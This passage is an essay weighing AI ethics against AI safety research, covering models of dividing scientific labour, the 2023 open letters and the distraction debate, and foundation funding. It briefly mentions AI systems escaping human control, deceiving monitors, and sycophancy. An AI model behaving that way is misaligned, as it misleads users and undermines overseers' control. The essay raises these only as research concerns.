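The best split is seven researchers on A and three on B. When nine people are already using A, a tenth adds only about 0.01 to the community's chance of success by joining them, but almost 0.06 by trying B alone. A researcher who only wants to be on the team most likely to succeed will still join A, because a team of ten using A has a 0.667 chance of success and a lone researcher using B has a 0.167 chance.

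Kitcher suggested that ambition could solve this. Suppose each successful team gets a prize, and every member is equally likely to win it. With seven people on A, each has a 0.622 ÷ 7, or about 0.089, chance of winning. With three on B, each has a chance of 0.1. Someone who moved from A to B would be one of four there, with a chance of about 0.083, so nobody on A gains by leaving. Someone who moved from B to A would fall to 0.08. The researchers therefore stay at seven and three, although none of them is trying to help the community. With other formulas, self-interested researchers can miss the best split or all get stuck on one method.

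In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used a similar idea to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule spreads people efficiently across research programmes when a second success would add little to the first. Felipe Romero objected in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, so a community may reward false findings.

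Kevin Zollman studied how long a community should stay divided. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. His report still persuaded almost everyone, and research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers nearly stopped for two decades. Two researchers later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers.

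Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, try the one they think better, and learn from their contacts' results. Groups in which everybody saw every result settled on the worse method more often than groups with fewer contacts, because a misleading early result reached everyone at once. Fully connected groups did better when their scientists were stubborn, but scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs to stay diverse long enough to test its options and then converge on one.

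These arguments offer only a limited defense of the gap between ethics and safety research. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested Zollman's claim about communication in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that whether it holds depends heavily on the model's parameters. The benefit of temporary diversity is better established, though Wu and O'Connor point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023) that whatever keeps scientists diverse can also delay their agreement on a theory that works.

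### Two harms are not two methods

A more basic problem with the defence is that Kitcher's chemists all want the same answer, so once one team finds the structure, it hardly matters that the other failed. Ethics and safety researchers mostly work on different problems, and success with one doesn't make up for failure with the other. Preventing an AI from escaping human control doesn't help people whom a biased model has rejected for jobs.

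Suppose instead that the two formulas give the chances of solving two different harms. If the harms are equally serious, six researchers should work on the first and four on the second, which solves 0.93 harms on average. If the first harm is twenty times as serious, all ten should work on it. The best split now depends on how serious each harm is as well as on the chances of success, which were all that mattered with a single problem. People in the two fields disagree about how serious each harm is, so the model doesn't determine how they should divide.

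Strevens's argument doesn't apply here either, since it assumes that later successes add little. Making hiring models fair doesn't reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe. Credit for discoveries may also draw researchers to fashionable or tractable problems that cause little harm. Kitcher distinguished dividing work within a field from dividing it between fields, and from deciding how much a society should spend on knowledge. He added that the need to retrain makes it hard for people to move between fields.

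The comparison works much better where ethics and safety researchers share a problem. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one such problem is working out why a model gave a particular answer. Ethics researchers ask whether someone refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers try to trace the computations inside the model, partly to monitor and control it. A bank's auditor and an engineer looking for signs of deception might both want to know whether a model's stated reason is its real one.

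But Kitcher's community gains from dividing only because everyone hears about a success. Suppose the seven researchers on method A and the three on method B never read each other's papers. The seven then have a 0.622 chance of getting an answer, compared with 0.667 if all ten had worked on A, and the three have only a 0.3 chance. Separate research on a shared problem therefore helps both groups if they eventually exchange results, but leaves both worse off if they don't.

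### What separation costs, and what it protects

The most obvious problem with this separation is that researchers may reinvent what others already know. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the largest overlap of methods in work on human values, where both fields try to learn what people want and make AI systems act on it. Safety researchers often do this by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Ethics researchers have asked whose values such systems should reflect. A safety team that treated a few hundred paid raters as representative of humanity would repeat a mistake that ethics researchers could have pointed out. Likewise, an ethics researcher who didn't know how the training works might recommend something that nobody could build. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of such reinvention but don't count how often it happens.

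Researchers talk across the fields more about values than about engineering. About 31% of the bridging papers, which discuss both fields, deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged ones. Roughly 20% of the disengaged papers are about making models robust, for instance against people who try to trick them, while none of the 59 bridging papers are. Bridging papers also mention discrimination more often than the rest but seem less likely to offer a method for reducing it, though that second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

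This matters because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalized groups. They also cite a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than doing either alone. Someone needs to test for these conflicts, but neither field is clearly responsible for doing so. Their lists of risks put emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, under safety, though one conversation can involve both. The gap in the engineering work is the best evidence in either study of a neglected concern.

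Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for work on "bridging problems", which are research problems that need knowledge from both fields. They don't want to merge the fields, and they recommend neither bridging communities, which means bringing the people together, nor bridging worldviews, which means reconciling their moral and political outlooks. One bridging problem is to establish what a safety test proves about a model, and another is to map how safeguards interfere with one another. They also propose joint work on the open release of models, on public oversight of companies that are racing each other, and on the safety of many AI systems acting together, a question on which they found only six papers between the fields.

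A researcher who moves alone to one of these problems may achieve little. Kitcher considered cases where a method is almost useless until enough people adopt it, so nobody gains by being the first to switch. He thought the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that a good division of work depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual choices.

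Separation also has benefits. It gives researchers time to master one set of skills, and two groups that work apart are less likely to make the same mistake. Researchers in both fields have found that popular tests of AI often don't measure what they are supposed to. Some ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure, while some safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect truthfulness might instead be detecting cues such as the word "not". Their agreement is better evidence than two papers by the same team would be. But working apart only helps catch errors on questions that both fields study. If safety researchers never look at hiring, they can't catch the other field's errors there.

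The best remedy is therefore fairly narrow. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that tests whether a model both resists attempts to trick it and treats different groups fairly, which would directly expose one of the conflicts. They also want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This would help with a paper on toxic language filters but would burden most others. Agreement between the fields is also informative because they work independently, and required collaboration would weaken that independence. A conference could instead find one reviewer from the other field whenever a paper needs it.

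An individual researcher's responsibilities depend largely on whether her work affects the other field's problem. Someone who measures bias in hiring models doesn't have to discuss superintelligence. A researcher choosing between two equally demanding projects has some reason to prefer one that fills a gap between the fields, if it would do much more good. This is the same conditional obligation that applied to Ana's choice of job. But an engineer who builds a filter for toxic language that her employer is about to release should find out whether it also blocks harmless posts by the people it is meant to protect. If it does, she has helped to harm them, and specializing in something other than fairness does not excuse her.

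## The open letters of 2023 and the charge of distraction

In 2023, AI ethics researchers accused people working on catastrophic risk of causing harm indirectly, saying that their warnings about extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. A badly made filter for toxic language, by contrast, harms people directly by blocking their posts.

### The exchange

The quarrel began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. FLI called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs, but also of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. More than 31,000 people have signed the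 letter. The first work cited in its footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models.

Four of that paper's authors objected on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with FLI that people should be able to tell synthetic media from real media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed that proposal. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important moral tasks, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. The harms they listed included the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds hides the people responsible, and they wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and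 answer for what their products do.

The four critics also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That was too strong, because FLI had asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for institutions to cope with economic disruption, though mostly as preparation for more powerful systems. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), FLI said that discrimination and other present harms also deserved work and that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive". But Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

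The signatories' views varied more than the argument suggested. *Why They're Worried* (2023) interviewed expert signatories and found that they did not clearly share the worries about extinction expressed in the letter, but spoke at length about immediate problems.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people already suffer. But the sentence itself, which was all that most newspaper readers saw, mentioned none of those harms.

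### Charges of ideology and of recklessness

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the complaint about ideology further in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argued that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that the same racism and ableism persist in the movement today, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Crary's *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) draws a similar connection through Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002.

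In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that one label for such loosely connected beliefs explains anything. Globaia says in a guide to the paper that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Even if the history is right, it doesn't show whether AI might escape human control, because the likelihood of a disaster doesn't depend on who first predicted it. But it gives outsiders a reason to ask whose interests the field has served.

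Gebru and Torres also make an argument in the paper that doesn't depend on the history. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they hold that nobody can design a system to be safe when its uses are undefined. Many people who work on catastrophic risk would agree.

Defenders of the warnings accuse the critics of dismissing a real danger. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The philosopher Huw Price replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His *Big bang, low bar* (2024) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would make the shuttle's seals fail, and seven people died.

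With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggested commercial aviation as a standard. Airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price took that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. *Nature* had no body of expertise that could put the risk that low, so Price called its dismissal "little short of reckless".

We can use this rule to decide when to take a danger seriously, but not how much to spend on it. Some might object that it lets anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster, but Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The charge of recklessness doesn't apply to everyone who doubts the danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would seek power, and holds that so much political concern needs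 a correspondingly strong argument. This challenge is a reason to examine the danger more closely.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is easier for Price to challenge. It infers from 60 years without self-improving AI that a catastrophe soon is unlikely, and concludes that governments should put present harms first. But it concedes that its data, which end in 2025, can't rule out later acceleration, and an unlikely catastrophe could still be far more probable than one in ten million.

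### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Neither the charge of ideology nor the charge of recklessness shows that one group's warnings leave the other group's victims worse off. The distraction argument tries to show it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, assembled it from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In slightly shortened form:

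1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) politicians focus their bills on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today.

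*Conclusion: discussion of existential risk distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today.*

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. (One of them, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with FLI, which published the pause letter.)

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry, and that investors could also pay for work on present harms. This seems right, since a company with a popular product hardly needs predictions of catastrophe to attract investors.

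On the second effect, they note that academics and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. Executives' influence therefore probably comes from the money and position they already have. But warning about extinction may still improve their role, because legislators then consult them as experts instead of making them answer for biased products.

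Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the third effect. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks, which would make little sense if it wanted to advertise danger. The evidence that executives talk about future risks is stronger now, since the heads of three AI companies publicly urged a slowdown in September 2026. This doesn't show that such talk draws attention away from present harms, though Swoboda and colleagues accept that it could if companies spoke only of abstract future systems and played down current harms.

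Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but not what they would have done without the warnings.

The second premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about extinction may instead make people more interested in AI's other risks. They grant that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased text from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but useless against extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

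That is a fair judgment of the evidence, but a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't show that none occurs. The critics also don't need all four effects to make their case. A legislative committee has limited time, and it can't spend the same afternoon on both extinction and hiring software. Whether it would otherwise have spent that afternoon on hiring software or on something unrelated to AI is a factual question.

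### What alarming headlines did to 10,800 people

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

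Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the existential risk headlines.

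| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Testing many hypotheses will turn up some effects by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for this. After the adjustment, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and nothing in the capability ratings suggests they became less worried about immediate harm. In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

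Only the −0.42 result fits the distraction argument. Perhaps a biased loan decision seems less serious just after reading about the end of humanity. But the result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one remains plausible. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

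A bigger limitation is that people can rate bias and extinction equally high, while a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them. The experiments measured how people felt just after reading a few headlines, not how years of warnings affect budgets, laws or newsroom space. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A blog post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open whether institutions' agendas,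 funding and regulation are affected.

### Newspapers, grants and public interest

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms reported in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered failures and limitations of AI systems. That last category includes extinction along with problems such as chatbots with weak guardrails, so extinction did not dominate the coverage. But the sample left out articles behind paywalls, and the totals don't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when the warnings began.

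*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compared 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI over time and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. If talk of catastrophic risk had been distracting people from those risks, the emphasis should have fallen in that period. The sample is small, and opinion writers are not typical of journalists.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that online searches for AI ethics topics held steady or grew after the letters, and that foundations kept funding AI ethics organizations. This is evidence against a collapse in support, but it doesn't rule out that support would have grown faster if nobody had warned of extinction.

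The warnings may have distracted few people because few were interested in them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and recommend talking about everyday harms to win support for regulation, so they had no obvious motive to find that extinction messages fail.

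However, their result doesn't rule out distraction among officials. They point out that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. A warning may therefore influence officials even if it doesn't interest voters.

Not all experts have shifted their focus to catastrophic risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 areas of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had 21.6%.

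### Failing to help and making things worse

If warnings about extinction do leave less attention for discrimination, whether this wrongs anyone depends on how it happens. In "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993), McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building and a firefighter who puts a net under him. If the firefighter then moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the first man die. If an enemy of the man pulls the net away, the enemy kills him, because the enemy removes help that somebody else provided, while the firefighter withdraws his own.

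A researcher who leaves discrimination work to study loss of control is like the firefighter. She has the latitude that a duty to help allows, though she may still have a conditional obligation to work where she would do much more good. A lobbyist who persuades legislators to delete a bias audit from a bill so that its tests for dangerous capabilities pass sooner is more like the enemy. He took away a protection that other people had nearly secured. He may mean well, but he needs a much stronger justification than the researcher.

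Competing for attention falls somewhere between these cases. A scientist who gets an honest warning onto the front page wrongs AI ethics researchers no more than if she had won a grant they also wanted. But when newspapers ignore discrimination, rejected job applicants lose the most, and they never entered any competition. So even an honest competitor should take some care not to make the applicants' position worse.

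The duty not to harm leaves less freedom, because neither good work elsewhere nor the wish for an easier life excuses breaking it. It isn't absolute, though. If a truthful warning makes extinction less likely, a scientist shouldn't suppress it because an editor might drop a story about credit scores, but she can give the warning without calling credit scores trivial.

Catastrophe warnings that serve companies are harder to judge because several people contribute to the harm. An executive who warns of extinction and uses the warning to argue against rules for present products is responsible for both. A professor who signed the same statement has only supplied words that the executive misuses, but once she knows about the misuse, her silence helps him, and she could object in public with little trouble. She could also ask the organizers of the next statement to mention present harms in the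 text that people sign, rather than in the press release.

Critics have the same duty toward the possible victims of a catastrophe. If they persuade a government to cancel preparations by calling the danger imaginary, and the danger is real, they have helped to remove those people's protection. This doesn't oblige critics to agree with the warnings or even to discuss them. An AI ethics researcher who never mentions extinction hasn't dismissed the risk, and one who publishes reasons for doubting it gives other people something to check. Gebru and colleagues gave reasons when they argued that companies must answer for what they build, but not when they called the apocalypse "fantasized".

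To show that either side has done harm, someone would have to find a protection that people lost because of what that side said. For the warnings, this might be a draft law that lost its bias clause after lobbying about extinction, or an agency that moved inspectors from discrimination cases to advanced models and cited the warnings as its reason. A researcher could also compare similar countries to see whether regulators opened fewer discrimination cases where extinction got more coverage.

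Evidence that dismissing the warnings caused harm might be a safety test or an emergency plan that officials cancelled because critics had called the danger a fantasy. Newsom's veto doesn't clearly qualify, because he objected that the bill could burden California's companies and that it overlooked smaller models. Swoboda and colleagues found no clear case of harm from the warnings, and Price, who argues from a principle of risk management, doesn't offer one from the dismissals. Until someone does, neither side has enough evidence to claim that the other's work has harmed people.

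## Foundations that fund one kind of harm

A foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes. This makes competition for money easier to establish than competition for attention, such as whether a warning about extinction distracts from discrimination. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major funder of catastrophic risk work. Ten American foundations support work on AI's present effects on people through a joint programme called Humanity AI.

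### What each funder gives, and why

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization that Geoffrey Irving leads. Biosecurity has a separate budget, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

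Coefficient Giving had not expected to grow this fast. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Berger had spent most of a career there on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. The letter explains that Berger's view changed because people who expected AGI soon had predicted the pace of progress much better than Berger had.

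The September announcement gives two reasons for hurrying. Transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors might arrive too, so organizations should grow now to use the money well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied that wave to AI companies' plans to go public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares, perhaps $70 billion, to a public benefit fund, according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

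Humanity AI, whose members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations, began in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The members made the pledge mainly because they think people affected by AI have too little say in it. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argued that the stakes were too high to leave decisions about AI to a few companies and their leaders.

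The members make their own grants in line with the programme and also pay into a pooled fund. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the fund's first round gave $8 million to 12 organizations and set aside $10 million for an open call. The AI Now Institute and DAIR, Gebru's research institute, received $500,000 each. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) reports that Humanity AI got its first executive director in July 2026. Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September.

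### Why the sums are hard to compare

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The comparison is rough, partly because Coefficient reports commitments, some of which cover several years. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three. Humanity AI's total may include grants that its members would have made anyway, and it omits whatever they spend on AI outside the programme. Both figures also exclude other donors, so they don't show total funding for either field.

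The categories don't match either. Some of Humanity AI's money goes to projects few people would call AI ethics work, such as $500,000 for Kinfolk Tech to reimagine how people remember through art and technology. Its security area covers automated lending decisions, but the open call takes only three of the five areas, and security isn't among them. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also rules out projects that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership. A statistician who only wanted to measure bias in lending software would need another funder.

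Coefficient also funds some work on harms short of catastrophe. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and incomes in a world that AI may transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) lists one example, a programme to help emerging economies withstand the loss of jobs to AI.

Coefficient also gives far more to people in need today than its AI budget suggests. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Of that, $2 billion is to expand work against malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Critics can fairly say that Coefficient mostly chooses bed nets and vaccines over audits of hiring software when it helps people who are suffering now,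 but not that it cares only about future or hypothetical people. Its staff would probably agree, and would defend the choice by arguing that bed nets and vaccines do more good per dollar.

### The value of the next dollar

Coefficient chooses causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, according to a copy of its funds page that the Longterm Wiki keeps. Importance is how much harm a problem does. Tractability is how much of the harm extra effort would remove, and neglectedness is how little other people already spend on it. These can look like three separate merits, but multiplied together they estimate how much good one more dollar would do:

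*Good from the next dollar = (good from solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem that a 1% rise in spending solves) × (percentage by which a dollar raises spending)*

The last factor is neglectedness. A gift of $1 million raises a $100 million budget by 1% but a $1 billion budget by only 0.1%. If two problems are equally important and tractable, the gift does ten times as much good in the smaller field. A funder using this test can therefore think that catastrophe is by far the worse danger and still send its next grant to work on discrimination, if other donors have already funded the best opportunities to prevent catastrophe.

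Berger writes that Coefficient wants an extra dollar to do about as much good in any of its funds, and that money should move if it doesn't. But according to the letter, many of the best grants don't fit this approach, because staff first had to find a founder or help build an organization before there was anything to fund. Coefficient also says that staff time is its main constraint. A cause may therefore stay neglected because staff lack the time to find projects in it, even if a dollar would do a lot of good there.

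The estimated chance of a catastrophe usually matters far more than neglectedness. The next table uses invented numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would take 40 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years, while present AI harms will take 100 million. Suppose also that a 1% rise in spending on either harm reduces it by the same percentage, and that work on catastrophic risk already gets ten times as much money as work on present harms.

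| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss in healthy years | Loss compared with present harms | Value of the next dollar on catastrophic risk compared with AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 billion | 320 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 3.2 billion | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.1% | 320 million | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.01% | 32 million | 0.32 times | 0.032 times |

The two fields are equally worth funding when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%. More than half of the researchers in the survey that Alexander cited put the chance at 10% or higher, so on these assumptions they should fund catastrophic risk work even though it has ten times the money. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero should fund work on present harms instead, so both sides can apply the test correctly and still disagree about every grant.

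Other inputs can change the answer too. If extra spending removes a share of the catastrophic risk only one-thirtieth as large as assumed, the two fields are about equal in the 10% row. If new donors multiply spending on catastrophic risk by ten, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth of its value. A funder who puts the chance at 1% should then switch to AI ethics work, even though the danger would be just as serious.

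Palfrey's reason for the Humanity AI pledge is harder to fit into the formula. If people have a right to a say in the systems that decide their loans and manage their work, preventing more harm to somebody else doesn't make up for denying them that say. A funder could put a number on the right, but many people who believe in it would think that doing so misunderstands it. The two funders might therefore still disagree about what to fund even if they agreed completely on the chance of catastrophe.

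### Two specialists and a harm they both care about

Specialist funders can divide the work badly, even though each is meant to cover what the other leaves out. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how.

Two funders have 100 each. One cares mostly about catastrophe and the other mostly about discrimination, but both care somewhat about AI-enabled fraud. Let *C*, *D* and *F* be the totals that the two of them together spend on catastrophe, discrimination and fraud. They value the result as follows:

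*Catastrophe funder: 0.85 log C + 0.05 log D + 0.10 log F*

*Discrimination funder: 0.05 log C + 0.85 log D + 0.10 log F*

With logarithms, each doubling of the money adds the same value, so each dollar adds less than the one before. If the logarithms are natural, the next dollar is worth the weight divided by the total.

Suppose each funder takes the other's giving as fixed. The catastrophe funder moves money between catastrophe and fraud until its next dollar is worth the same on either:

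*0.85 ÷ C = 0.10 ÷ F, so F = 0.118 × C*

The discrimination funder does the same with its own main cause, so *D* equals *C*. The three totals must add up to 200:

*C + C + 0.118 × C = 200, so C = 94.4 and F = 11.1*

Each funder gives 94.4 to its main cause and 5.6 to fraud. But if either controlled the whole 200, it would divide the money in proportion to its weights and give fraud 10%, or 20.

| Who decides | Catastrophe | Discrimination | Fraud |
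|---|---|---|---|
| Each funder alone | 94.4 | 94.4 | 11.1 |
| The catastrophe funder, with all 200 | 170 | 10 | 20 |
| The discrimination funder, with all 200 | 10 | 170 | 20 |
| Both, by an agreement to give fraud 10 each | 90 | 90 | 20 |

Both funders, by their own valuations, prefer the agreement in the last row to deciding alone. When they decide alone, they don't reach it because a funder that gives a dollar to fraud has a dollar less for its main cause, while the other funder gets the same benefit without paying for it. The agreement is also fragile, because once the catastrophe funder has paid its 10, the discrimination funder does best, by its own valuation, if it cuts its gift to about 1.6.

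So specialization has worked well for catastrophe and discrimination, which get plenty of money from the funders who care most about them. But it has left fraud with little more than half the money both funders want it to get, even though they agree on how much it matters.

The shortfall grows with the number of funders. If ten funders have 100 each, each has a different main cause, and all give fraud a weight of 0.10, fraud gets about 12 of their combined 1,000, though each funder wants it to get 100. The shortfall nearly disappears if one of two funders is much richer. With budgets of 1,000 and 100, fraud gets about 105, close to the 110 that both want, and the richer funder pays all of it.

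Humanity AI's ten members look more like the first of these variations, since some care most about education and others about labor or the arts. A pooled fund is a sensible response, though in its first round the fund had announced only about $18 million of its $500 million. Coefficient is closer to the rich funder, which has good reason to pay for a shared concern without waiting for others.

Testing whether one safeguard undermines another probably falls between the two fields, since neither has clearly taken it on. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". But it is a call for AI safety initiatives, so a problem between the fields might not qualify.

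### Who must fill a gap

Suppose addressing a harm costs $100, and ten equally rich funders ought to pay $10 each. If five refuse, must the other five still pay only $10 each, or must they pay $20?

The philosopher Liam Murphy (2000) would say 10. He defends a compliance condition, under which a principle of beneficence may not demand a greater sacrifice from a person because other people fail to do their part. The willing funders have each paid their fair share, so they have done all that the duty requires, even though half the need remains. Murphy sees helping as a shared duty and thinks it unfair to pass one person's share to another. He doesn't rely on the demandingness objection, which he thinks mostly defends the status quo.

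The condition limits how much a funder must sacrifice, not how it must spend the money. If the 100 was for a testing laboratory that can't open with less, Murphy's five funders don't have to spend their 50 on half a laboratory and can instead fund something that works at that size.

Chappell (2008), in *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, argued that if it is unfair that willing donors pay more because others don't give their share, it is much more unfair that people in desperate need go without help for the same reason. The people in need did nothing wrong either, and they lose far more.

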